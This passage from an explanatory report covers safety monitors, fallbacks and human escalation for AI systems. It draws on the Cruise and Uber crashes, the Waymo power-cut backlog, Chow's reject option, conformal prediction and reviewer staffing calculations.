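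A behaviour monitor, such as a speed limit, a virtual fence or the scanner on the warehouse vehicle, checks the AI's outputs or their effects. These monitors can be simple and independent of the AI, but they only catch errors that break a written rule. If the AI delivers the wrong pallet to the right bay at a safe speed, the scanner won't react. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, note that a monitor may also reject an action that is better than anything its rules allow for, so the rules limit how much the AI can improve on conventional methods. Monitoring the state of the whole system instead of each command helps. If the state changes slowly enough, the monitor can leave the AI free until the last moment when it is still safe to step in.

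Some outputs can be checked in full before anyone uses them. Adelard gives the examples of modelling a design that an AI has proposed and testing a planned sequence of actions on a simulation of the plant. An AI that produces 99 bad warehouse layouts and one excellent one can still be useful if the check reliably finds the good one.

The monitor also has to fail for different reasons from the AI. The earlier estimate of one collision in 100,000 hours, for an AI that steers at an obstacle every 10 hours, depends on this. Suppose the owner replaces the scanner with software that uses the AI's own camera, to save money. If 1 percent of the AI's steering errors come from glare that also blinds this software, collisions will happen about once in 1,000 hours, even if the software is otherwise flawless.

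### Choosing a fallback

Once the monitor has found a problem, something has to take over. The main options are:

| Fallback | In the warehouse | When it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded output | Cap the speed at 1 m/s | Every action within the limits is safe | The limits also block useful actions |
| Simpler controller | Follow a painted line back to the charging bay | Conventional software can do a reduced version of the job | Many tasks that need AI have no conventional version |
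| Handover to a person | A dispatcher steers by remote control | The system stays safe until the person is ready | The person needs time to understand the situation |
| Safe stop | Cut the motor and brake | There is a safe state within reach | The vehicle may stop in a dangerous place |

A company replacing an older control system with AI already has a simpler controller. Winther and Fredriksen suggest keeping it alongside the AI and using a monitor to select, many times a second, which of the two has control. Companies that use AI for something new rarely have this option, so Adelard expects most handovers to go to a person.

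However, people can't take over a moving vehicle in half a second, and they may not take over well even with more time. Another fallback therefore usually needs to act before the handover. The warehouse vehicle can slow down when its scanner detects something 6 metres away, stop at 3 metres, and only then call the dispatcher, who can take a minute to look around.

This sequence relies on a safe state, which an aircraft in flight doesn't have, so its fallback has to keep flying and land. Sha describes the Boeing 777, whose normal flight-control software is sophisticated and was written for that aircraft. Its backup is a simpler controller based on control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the simpler controller can handle. Such a fallback has to work for hours instead of seconds,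 and it restricts the main controller on every flight, including the great majority in which nothing goes wrong. A new AI system may also have no simpler controller with a long record of use to serve as its fallback.

Stopping is usually, but not always, a safe fallback for a driverless car. The industry calls the car's safe state a "minimal risk condition". Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in driverless car safety, points out that the standard definition requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) concludes that the term is at best relative. Stopping on the hard shoulder is usually safer than driving at 60 miles an hour with a failed sensor, but stopping on a level crossing is not.

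### The price of false triggers

A monitor can also trigger the fallback too often. Suppose one in 1,000 of the vehicle's decisions involves unfamiliar conditions, and the monitor catches 99 percent of these but also raises a false alarm in 1 percent of ordinary decisions. At 100 decisions a day, the vehicle will stop for a genuine reason about once every ten days and unnecessarily about once a day. About ten in eleven alarms will be false, even though the monitor sounds very accurate. Making it less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the genuine cases.

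Winther and Fredriksen consider unnecessary triggers much easier to accept because they regard them as a problem of reliability instead of safety. That is reasonable in a warehouse, where a needless stop wastes a minute or two. On a road, the fallback can cause a crash. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated hard braking by driverless cars operated by Cruise. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) lists 7,632 hard-braking events and finds that Cruise cars contributed to 10 reported crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist. NHTSA counted events by how sharply the car slowed, whether or not the braking was appropriate, so the total doesn't show how many were false triggers. But Cruise recalled its software because the cars could brake unexpectedly, for instance after wrongly predicting the path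 of a vehicle close behind.

NHTSA also looked at Cruise cars that had stopped and couldn't continue. None of these incidents led to a crash or an injury, and NHTSA concluded that the risk depends heavily on where the car stops and whether its hazard lights make it visible. However, NHTSA looked only at crashes and injuries. San Francisco officials had complained that stranded cars blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews, so Cruise still had a reason to get its cars out of the road quickly.

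### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside was crossing a San Francisco junction next to a Nissan with a human driver. According to Koopman's reconstruction, the Nissan hit a pedestrian at 21.7 miles an hour and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped with her trapped underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it moved again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

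The car was carrying out its fallback. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software was designed to respond to any collision by either keeping the car where it was or pulling it over out of traffic, depending on factors such as the location of the impact and how severe it seemed. The software misclassified this collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over. Cruise later changed the software and said the new version would have kept the car where it was.

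Engineers who investigated the crash reported no hardware or software failure. A monitor that checked only for such failures would have detected nothing wrong, because the fault was in the designers' assumptions about what would happen after a collision.

The fallback also lacked the simplicity that makes a simplex design trustworthy. To pull over, a car has to perceive its surroundings, locate itself on a map and plan a path, the abilities a crash is most likely to impair. Here the software judged the type of impact from tracking data recorded just before the collision, when the car's body blocked its laser sensors' view of much of the pedestrian. A map error also contributed to the decision to move.

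Cruder checks worked better. The car had lost track of the pedestrian by the time it hit her, but it braked because something was in the road ahead. Later, its wheels slipped against her body, and a check for abnormal movement stopped the car. Without that check, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Koopman thinks the car should have waited briefly for help. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. He would also rule out any movement after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who might be under the car. A car stopped in a traffic lane can be hit from behind, but a few extra seconds there seem a small risk when the software hasn't identified what the car hit.

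Cruise emphasised that the Nissan's driver had caused the accident. In a report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, the law firm Quinn Emanuel agreed that the accident wouldn't have happened without that driver's actions, but it left engineers to assess the safety of the cars. Koopman accepts the point about the Nissan but considers it incomplete, because other people's mistakes are part of ordinary traffic and a driverless car has to respond to them sensibly.

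### Testing a fallback before it is needed

After the crash, Cruise reviewed past driving data and ran simulations to estimate how often a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen. Its estimate was once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. If so, a road test of 10 million miles would have a 37 to 90 percent chance of including no such collision. Ordinary driving is therefore a poor test of a fallback, and testers have to trigger it on purpose.

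When a monitor and a trusted controller are all that prevents an accident, Winther and Fredriksen say that developers must show three things:

1. The monitor detects that the system has left its limits and switches control before the situation becomes unsafe.
2. The trusted controller can then avoid an unsafe state.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the trusted controller fail.

For the warehouse vehicle, testers can check the monitor by placing dummies at various distances and timing the response. They can test the brake with the heaviest permitted load on a wet floor. For the third requirement, they can crash the AI's software, flood the vehicle's network with data or delay the AI's commands, and see whether the brake still works on time. Nesti and colleagues reduced the risk of such interference by running the AI and the trusted controller in separate partitions of the same computer,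 so that a fault or cyberattack in one shouldn't reach the other.

A simple fallback can be tested often enough to produce useful statistics. If the scanner and brake handled 30,000 staged approaches without a failure, the zero-failure bound would give 95 percent confidence that they fail no more than once in 10,000 approaches. At one approach a minute, that test takes 500 hours. Showing directly that the whole vehicle has no more than one collision in 100,000 hours would take 300,000 hours without a collision, or about 34 years of continuous driving. The shorter test is valid only if the staged approaches resemble those the AI produces. If the AI tends to fail at blind corners, 30,000 approaches down a straight aisle are weak evidence that the fallback will work when it is needed.

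Detectors of unfamiliar conditions are harder to test, because testers have to find examples that the developers didn't think of. The National Academies recommend keeping some unusual objects out of the training data and having a separate team collect the test cases. Even then, nobody can check before deployment whether those objects are typical of what the system will meet. Developers are also poor judges of what is realistic. After the crash, Cruise staff called it unrealistic to expect the car to keep track of a pedestrian through such an impact.

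The monitor's decisions also need checking, and its own log can be misleading. If a car brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been pointless. Salako and Muhammad recommend reconstructing what would have happened without the monitor. In simulation, testers can record complete runs with the monitor switched off, then replay them with it on and count both the accidents it misses and the times it intervenes unnecessarily. Testers should record these two kinds of error separately, because Salako and Muhammad show that a log that doesn't distinguish them can make unreliable software look dangerously good, even to an assessor trying to be cautious.

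People who are part of the fallback also need practice. Cruise had a written plan for serious incidents, but staff abandoned it during the crisis because it involved too much manual work. The remote operators seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but the company's crisis team worked it out for itself more than six hours later. Koopman recommends regular drills, which would probably have exposed both problems.

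### Should the effort go into the AI or the layers around it?

Winther and Fredriksen would put most of the effort into the layers around the AI. They argue that restricting the AI until someone can prove it safe loses much of its value. If a monitor and fallback guarantee safety whatever the AI does, the developer can use the most capable model available and even let it keep learning in service. They suggest that a car could stay in its lane by following a cable buried in the road and avoid collisions using radar and simple rules, leaving the AI to make the ride smoother.

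In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of software agents built on generative AI. They argue that an AI with more freedom needs more structure around it, and that its freedom should grow only when each safety property has a measurable warning signal, a response fixed in advance and a named person to escalate to. They propose this framework but don't test whether it works.

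The National Academies think the AI itself has to improve. In their view, training gives too little weight to rare events, and developers must redesign learned components to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout the operational design domain. Monitors can't fully make up for these weaknesses, because a monitor that interprets camera images will often be a learned component with the same problems. Buried cables are also practical only on roads where somebody will pay to install them.

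The Cruise crash gives each side some support. The simple checks around the AI limited the harm, but better perception could have prevented the collision. The pedestrian entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, when she was about 21 feet away. The car could have avoided her completely if it had braked at once, but it didn't send the command to brake until half a second later.

When the harm is easier to describe than the right behaviour, it makes sense to start with the protective layers. The scanner on the warehouse vehicle doesn't have to identify obstacles or choose the best route, and its owner can test it thoroughly in a few weeks. Improving the AI is still worthwhile, because each error it avoids prevents one use of the brake and one interruption to the work.

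Layered safeguards do much less when a harmful decision looks like an ordinary one. A rule can block a prescription for ten times the normal dose, but no simple rule can catch the wrong drug prescribed at a normal dose because of a plausible but mistaken diagnosis. Stopping the whole system would leave patients untreated, so the practical fallback here is often to pass the individual decision to someone who can judge it.

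## When should the AI pass a decision to a person?

Escalation takes a person's time and delays the decision, so it is worthwhile only when letting the AI act alone would be worse on average. Suppose an AI pays a company's supplier invoices, a wrong payment costs $10,000, and a clerk can review an invoice for $50. Assume for now that the clerk never makes a mistake. If the AI has a probability p of being wrong about an invoice, paying it without review has an expected cost of p × $10,000. This equals the $50 cost of review when p is 0.5 percent, so the AI should escalate every invoice with a higher chance of error.

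### The reject option

Under this rule, usually called the reject option, the AI passes a decision to a person when the probability of an error exceeds the cost of review divided by the cost of the error. C. K. Chow worked it out in 1970 for programs that sort inputs into categories. No other rule has a lower expected cost if the probabilities are correct. With a $50 review, the threshold is 10 percent for a $500 error and 0.005 percent for a $1 million error. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows the cost of review to differ between cases. If an invoice needs a lawyer who charges $400 instead of a $50 review, the threshold for a $10,000 error rises from 0.5 percent to 4 percent.

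*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that the AI only has to determine which side of the threshold a case is on, not its exact probability. An invoice with a 0.1 percent chance of error and one with a 0.01 percent chance get the same treatment if both are below the threshold.

But even this is difficult when the threshold is strict. If an AI reports 99.9 percent confidence on invoices but gets one in 50 of them wrong, it will pay many that it should escalate. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) describes earlier work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are significantly wrong. They proposed separate thresholds for different categories, but each threshold needs its own evidence. By the zero-failure bound, a company must check about 600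 invoices in a category and find no errors to show that the category's error rate is below 0.5 percent.

### When the reviewer also makes mistakes

Now suppose the clerk gets 2 percent of the escalated invoices wrong. Escalating one costs $50 for the review plus an expected $200 for the clerk's errors, so the AI should escalate only above a 2.5 percent chance of error. In general, if r is the clerk's chance of error, escalation pays when

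(p − r) × $10,000 > $50.

Only the difference between the two error rates counts, and both have to refer to the same kind of invoice. The clerk's overall average can be misleading:

| Kind of invoice | AI's chance of error | Clerk's chance of error | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 4% | 1% | Escalate |
| In a language the clerk reads badly | 4% | 6% | Let the AI decide |
| Possible skilful forgery | 40% | 40% | Neither: phone the supplier |

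The AI is equally unsure about the first two kinds, so a threshold on its confidence would treat them the same. In learning to defer, a method that Madras, Pitassi and Zemel described in 2018, developers train the AI on cases that include both the reviewer's answer and the correct one, so that it learns which cases the reviewer handles better. This requires many cases that people have already decided, which a new system may not have. The training also goes out of date when different reviewers take over or the same reviewers start to rely on the AI.

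### Coverage and the errors that remain

Coverage is the share of decisions the AI makes without escalating. Raising the confidence threshold for acting alone lowers coverage and usually lowers the error rate among the decisions the AI still makes alone. Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Map*, measured this trade-off in car security, where analysts match public descriptions of software vulnerabilities to a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. In the study, the language model GPT-5.2 proposed the matches, and a small statistical model estimated the chance that each was right. The system automatically accepted matches whose estimated chance was above a threshold and sent most of the others to an analyst.

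For 58 recent vulnerabilities, GPT-5.2 proposed 185 matches, of which 73 were correct. Heo and colleagues tried three thresholds:

| Confidence needed to accept | Accepted automatically | Coverage | Wrong among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 125 | 68% | 58 (46%) |
| 0.38 | 83 | 45% | 23 (28%) |
| 0.74 | 49 | 26% | 6 (12%) |

Lowering the threshold from 0.74 to 0.38 adds 34 automatic acceptances, and 17 of them are wrong. This is easy to miss if you look only at the overall average, because 72 percent of all accepted matches are correct. Chow's rule avoids judging the added acceptances by that average because it applies to each case separately.

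Even the strictest setting let through one wrong match in eight. Heo and colleagues intend this setting for uses where nobody checks the accepted matches, which seems optimistic for safety work. GPT-5.2 also failed to propose 25 correct matches. No threshold could recover these, because the AI can only escalate matches it has proposed.

### Conformal prediction as a trigger

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a trigger with a guaranteed average error rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it to build KnowNo, a planner for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. If someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, a language model lists up to four possible actions, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each a confidence score. The basic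 method then works as follows:

1. The developers collect scenarios whose right answer they know. KnowNo used 400.
2. For each scenario, they record the model's confidence in the right answer.
3. They rank these 400 scores from highest to lowest and choose a cut-off. For a target of 85 percent, they multiply 401 by 0.85 and round up, which gives the 341st score.
4. In a new scenario, the robot keeps every option that scores at least as high as the cut-off. If exactly one is left, it acts. Otherwise it asks a person.

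Suppose the cut-off is 0.2. If the plastic bowl scores 0.6 and the metal bowl 0.3, the robot keeps both and asks which one to use. If they score 0.85 and 0.1, it puts the plastic bowl in the microwave without asking.

On average, the right answer will be among the options kept in at least 85 percent of new scenarios. This holds even if the model's confidence scores are poor, because the system then asks more questions instead of making more errors. In tests with a kitchen robot, KnowNo chose the right plan 87 percent of the time and asked for help in 67 percent of cases. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with the weaker GPT-3.5, KnowNo still chose the right plan 87 percent of the time but asked for help in 86 percent of cases.

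The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The new scenarios come from the same mix as the calibration scenarios, and each is independent of the others.
- The person always gives the right answer when asked.
- The text given to the language model correctly describes the objects in the scene.
- The robot can carry out the plan it chooses. In the kitchen, it completed only 76 percent of the tasks, although 87 percent of its plans were right.

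A new setting can break the first assumption without warning. If a different kitchen has metal bowls that look like plastic ones, the model may be confident and wrong, so only one option passes the cut-off and the robot acts without asking. The robot could even ask for help less often while making more errors.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If a tenth of the scenarios involve glass containers and the robot gets every one of them wrong, it can still meet the 85 percent target as long as it fails in no more than about one in 18 of the rest. An owner who needs the guarantee to hold for glass has to calibrate on glass scenarios separately.

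Later work has reduced the number of questions and relaxed some assumptions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model so fewer options pass the cut-off, but it still assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. The robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each, and checks which results match the instruction. If one clearly does, it acts. If several different results might be what the user wants, it asks a question. If none will work, it asks a person to guide the arm and later learns from the correction.

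This distinction saves effort, because answering a question is much easier than steering a robot arm. In a cup-moving task, people had to intervene in about 6 percent of the robot's steps, compared with 10 percent when a person watched throughout and decided when to intervene. Yuan and colleagues also recalibrate the cut-off after each round of learning, because the old one was set for the robot's earlier behavior.

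### Setting a threshold with little data

All of these methods need labelled cases, and a new system has few. For a 0.5 percent error target, conformal prediction needs at least 199 calibration cases. With fewer, the cut-off has to admit every option, so the AI escalates everything. With exactly 199, the worst-scoring case sets the cut-off.

Looser targets need less data, but the true success rate still depends heavily on which calibration cases the developers happened to collect. With 80 cases, the number Yuan and colleagues used, and a target of 85 percent, the true rate will typically be between about 77 and 92 percent. Ren and colleagues dealt with this by using a stricter cut-off, chosen so that 99 out of 100 calibration sets would meet the target, but a stricter cut-off makes the AI ask more questions.

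Heo and colleagues show how uncertain a threshold can be. They chose theirs using 62 vulnerabilities, then repeatedly drew new samples from the 62 and chose again each time to see how much the result depended on those particular cases. The strictest threshold was 0.74, but its 95 percent interval ran from 0.43 to 0.94.

They then applied thresholds from across this interval to the separate test cases, and between 78 and 90 percent of the accepted matches were correct. Heo and colleagues conclude that the wide interval reflects a choice between accuracy and coverage and doesn't make the system unstable. This is partly fair because accuracy didn't collapse anywhere in the interval. But the error rate among accepted matches varied from 10 to 22 percent, so an unlucky sample could have more than doubled the number of mistakes that nobody reviews. Coverage would also have changed, altering the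 analysts' workload.

A cautious owner can start by having people review every decision and use those reviews as calibration data. When the AI begins to act alone, the threshold for acting without review should be near the strict end of its plausible range.

The owner also has to keep checking a random sample of the decisions that the AI doesn't escalate. Otherwise, people see only the escalated cases and never learn about mistakes the AI made with high confidence. If the AI handles 3,000 invoices a day, checking 2 percent costs $3,000 a day and produces the 600 checked invoices in ten days.

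### Triggers that need no confidence score

Some decisions should go to a person however confident the AI is. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, distinguish escalation, which the AI starts when it judges that it shouldn't continue, from a checkpoint, where the process always stops for a person. A checkpoint suits a step that is known in advance to need review, and it doesn't depend on the AI recognising its own limits. Simple rules can cover much of the ground between the two:

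| Trigger | Rule for the invoice AI | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible action | A person releases every transfer that the bank can't recall | Many small reversible errors |
| High stakes | A person approves payments over $20,000 | A large bill split into small ones |
| Outside its scope | Refunds, wages and taxes go to a person | Unusual cases within its scope |
| Disagreement | The AI's total differs from the purchase order | Errors that both records share |
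| Novelty | A supplier's first invoice or new bank details | Fraud by an established supplier |

These rules are useful from the first day because they require no operating data. Software outside the AI should enforce them wherever possible. Safin and Balta recommend building limits into the tools an AI uses so that, for example, the payment system blocks a $30,000 transfer even if the AI requests one.

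The owner can sometimes make an action reversible instead of having the AI escalate it. Safin and Balta call this write staging. The AI prepares a draft, which takes effect only after a separate step. For example, if payments wait in a pending list until the evening, a clerk can cancel a wrong one during the day, so the AI needs to interrupt people less often.

Disagreement between models, or between one model's repeated answers, is a good reason to escalate, but agreement is weak evidence that a decision is right. Dai and colleagues warn that a second AI model often shares the first one's training data and blind spots. Asking the same model several times has a similar weakness. When Heo and colleagues relied only on how consistently GPT-5.2 repeated a match, their score ranked a correct match above an incorrect one about 70 percent of the time. The figure rose to 87 percent when they added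 a separate check of each match against the text of the vulnerability report. The check also used GPT-5.2, so the improvement seems to have come from the comparison with the evidence.

Owners can relax a checkpoint as evidence accumulates. Safin and Balta describe a public body that used AI to sort incoming documents and email them to the right department. At first an expert approved every email. As the AI became more accurate, the organisation removed this checkpoint and escalated only documents with low confidence scores. A misaddressed email did little harm because the recipient could notice the mistake.

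### What to send, and what happens if nobody answers

An escalation only helps if the person can quickly understand what to decide. Safin and Balta warn that requests which are too frequent or too vague erode people's trust in the system. KnowNo's requests are specific: the robot turns the remaining options into a question, so the person only has to choose. For decisions with more at stake, the message should contain:

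- the decision needed and the available options
- the rule or score that triggered the escalation
- the evidence for and against each option
- what the AI has already done and what is on hold
- the deadline, what will happen if it passes, and who is responsible.

For example, the invoice AI could report that a supplier has asked for $18,000 to go to a new bank account, and that the name on the account doesn't match the one in the contract. It could attach both documents and let the clerk choose whether to pay, reject or hold the invoice. It would also say that the payment is on hold, and that the finance manager will take over if the clerk hasn't answered by 5 p.m. Dai and colleagues would also have the system log its state, the trigger, the action taken and the reason, so that someone can check later whether the escalation was justified.

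Designers have to decide in advance what happens when nobody answers the AI's request. Holding an invoice overnight usually does little harm, so waiting is a good default there. A request about medicine that a patient needs tonight can't wait, so if nobody answers, it has to go to another clinician well before the delay becomes dangerous. The system should never treat silence as approval for an irreversible action, since people are most likely to miss a message when they are overloaded.

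Waiting isn't safe for a car that has stopped in a junction, so a fallback has to take over if nobody answers within a set time.

### How many reviewers?

Suppose an AI makes 2,000 decisions an hour and escalates 5 percent of them, and each review takes four minutes. That is 100 reviews and 400 minutes of work every hour, enough to occupy 6.7 reviewers completely. Seven would seem to be enough, but requests don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives these average waits:

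| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Overloaded | Keeps growing |
| 7 | 95% | About 10 minutes |
| 8 | 83% | About 1.6 minutes |
| 9 | 74% | About half a minute |

One or two extra reviewers greatly shorten the average wait, even though they leave everyone with idle time. Cutting the team from nine to seven to save money makes the wait about twenty times as long.

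A surge is much harder to absorb. If the escalation rate rises fivefold to 25 percent, the work would fully occupy 33 reviewers. A team of nine can complete 135 reviews an hour, so with 500 new requests an hour, the queue grows by 365 every hour. If the surge lasts one hour, the last person in the queue waits about 2.7 hours. Once requests return to the normal rate of 100 an hour, the team needs more than ten hours to clear the backlog.

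Escalations are likely to come in surges because they often have a common cause. For example, the AI can become unsure about hundreds of cases at once when a supplier changes its invoice format or a storm covers every car's cameras with rain. Staffing for the average number of escalations is therefore unsafe if delay can cause harm.

During a surge, it is often safer to take on less work, deal with the most urgent requests first, and look for one decision that settles many cases than to lower the escalation rate. For example, a clerk who confirms a supplier's new invoice format once can release all the invoices that use it. Chow's rule seems to support escalating less, because a long queue raises the cost of each review. If the delay costs another $200 per invoice, the threshold for escalation rises from 0.5 to 2.5 percent. But whatever caused the surge may also have made the AI's confidence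 scores unreliable.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the city, designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The staff give advice but don't take control of the car, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

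According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but a spike in their requests for confirmation created a backlog, and the slow answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these requests out of caution early in its deployment and said it was now adapting them to its current scale.

Waymo's (2026) filing with California's utilities regulator gives a timeline. The first traffic signals went dark at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 p.m. Waymo started recalling cars to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests from the cars rose far above normal. The cars wait until somebody answers, so some of them stayed where they were at the junctions. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and sped up its efforts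 to park or recall the cars.

Some reports exaggerate the number of cars involved. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, describes over 1,500 stalled vehicles. But Waymo's filing shows only 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. These cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and one car could stop several times. After over 96 percent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Some stops had nothing to do with dark signals, and Waymo says they included ordinary traffic delays.

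The smaller number of cars still caused serious problems. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. City dispatchers had trouble reaching the company, and KQED reports that one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. The surge had therefore overloaded the company's emergency phone line as well as the service that answered the cars. Since July 2026, a state law has required operators to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

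KQED reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country, or one for every 43. Even if all 70 had been on duty and free to help San Francisco, they would have needed about 12 minutes to answer one request from each of the 829 cars, at a minute per answer. That staffing could be ample on an ordinary day, when few cars ask for help at the same time. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so remote staff might have to move particular cars first.

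Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. A person can also now mark a whole region as having no power, and that one decision replaces hundreds of nearly identical requests. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a Waymo manager who said that cars in such a region don't need to contact remote staff about dark signals.

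The change also removes a check in conditions that the cars rarely meet. Waymo's best evidence that this is safe is the 7,000 crossings, which KQED says took place without incident. By the zero-failure bound, that would put the risk of an incident below about one in 2,300 crossings. However, remote staff had confirmed some of those crossings, and all 7,000 took place in one city on one day. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how the cars would perform without any confirmation, or in a blackout with heavy rain.

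Marking a blackout also doesn't help when cars stall for other reasons. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that stalled Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations. In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after cars that couldn't get through flooded streets caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Since nobody can prepare a special instruction for every cause, the cars also need a general time-out. After waiting a minute or two for an answer, a car could, for example, leave the junction by a route it has already checked and park.

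## Can human supervisors catch the AI's mistakes?

In the invoice calculations, the clerk had a fixed error rate of zero or 2 percent. But how many errors real reviewers catch depends on how often the AI is wrong and whether they form their own opinion before seeing its answer.

### Why people miss errors

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more of these after the first half hour. Lisanne Bainbridge applied such findings to automated industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can, then leave people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Monitoring is dull work that people do badly. Taking over is harder than routine operation because something has already gone wrong, and operators who no longer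 run the plant every day are out of practice.

People also miss errors more often when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures resembling airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one in 100 did. If people reviewing AI output behave the same way, they will catch a smaller share of its errors as the AI improves and errors become rarer.

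Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, distinguishes errors of omission, in which a reviewer overlooks a problem because the AI didn't flag it, from errors of commission, in which the reviewer follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. Stein describes cockpit simulations in which pilots shut down an engine after a false automated alert, although they had previously said they wouldn't.

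Someone who only watches a system also knows less about what is going on than someone who operates it. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society warns in *AI Guardrails for Human Use* that this loss of situation awareness makes people worse at taking over.

Adelard breaks the supervisor's job into steps. A dispatcher watching the warehouse vehicle first has to suspect that something is wrong, then confirm it, prevent further harm, find the cause and get it corrected. A dispatcher who can't do one of these has to reach somebody who can. Adelard expects these steps to get harder as autonomy increases, until people can do little more than study logs and trends afterwards.

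### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was running an early driverless system, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over when it failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a timeline. The car was approaching at 45 miles an hour when it detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software tracked her but never recognised her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The operator had a clear line of sight throughout but was looking down towards her phone, and records show that her account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

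NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and described it as a typical effect of automation complacency. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least hit her at a lower speed. But NTSB also criticised Uber, which had made the operator's job more difficult and removed much of what could have compensated for a lapse:

- Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its software was driving.
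- Its software would not brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, even to make it less severe. The design relied on the operator for that.
- Until autumn 2017 there were two people in each car. Uber then cut this to one, who also had to label unusual events on a tablet.
- A camera filmed the operators, but managers seldom checked the videos, and usually only after somebody had reported a possible offence.

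In less than a year, even these infrequent checks found 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The true number was probably higher, which suggests the job itself was part of the problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at the videos of the operator who crashed.

Uber later kept the Volvo's emergency braking on during tests and allowed its own software to brake hard in any emergency. Both changes reduce the harm when the operator isn't paying attention.

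### Handing control over and back

Even a willing person needs time to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 45 miles an hour, a car covers almost a third of a mile in 25.7 seconds. Drivers react faster in an emergency, but they may take the wheel before they understand the situation.

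The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission list six matters that designers should settle before people share control with an AI. The answers here are examples for the warehouse vehicle:

| Matter to settle | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What the person must know about the system | The dispatcher knows that the cameras may miss clear plastic sheeting |
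| How people monitor the AI | A screen shows the planned route and all recent forced stops |
| How the AI monitors itself | It reports a dirty or blocked camera |
| How anyone recognises that a person is needed | The scanner has stopped the vehicle, or the dispatcher sees it heading for a closed aisle |
| How control passes to the person | The vehicle stops, plays the last 30 seconds of video and waits for the dispatcher to accept control |
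| When and how control returns to the AI | The dispatcher confirms that the aisle is clear, and the vehicle restarts at walking pace |

Designers can easily neglect the last of these. If a wet floor caused the handover, the floor may still be wet when the dispatcher hands control back.

The regulators also point out that an AI is very different from the equipment reactor operators know. Operators can memorise a plant's logic circuits, and they learn to trust their gauges because faults are usually easy to spot. They have much less to check an AI against, so some may second-guess everything it does, while others may trust it so completely that their checks are worthless.

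### When the AI gives wrong advice

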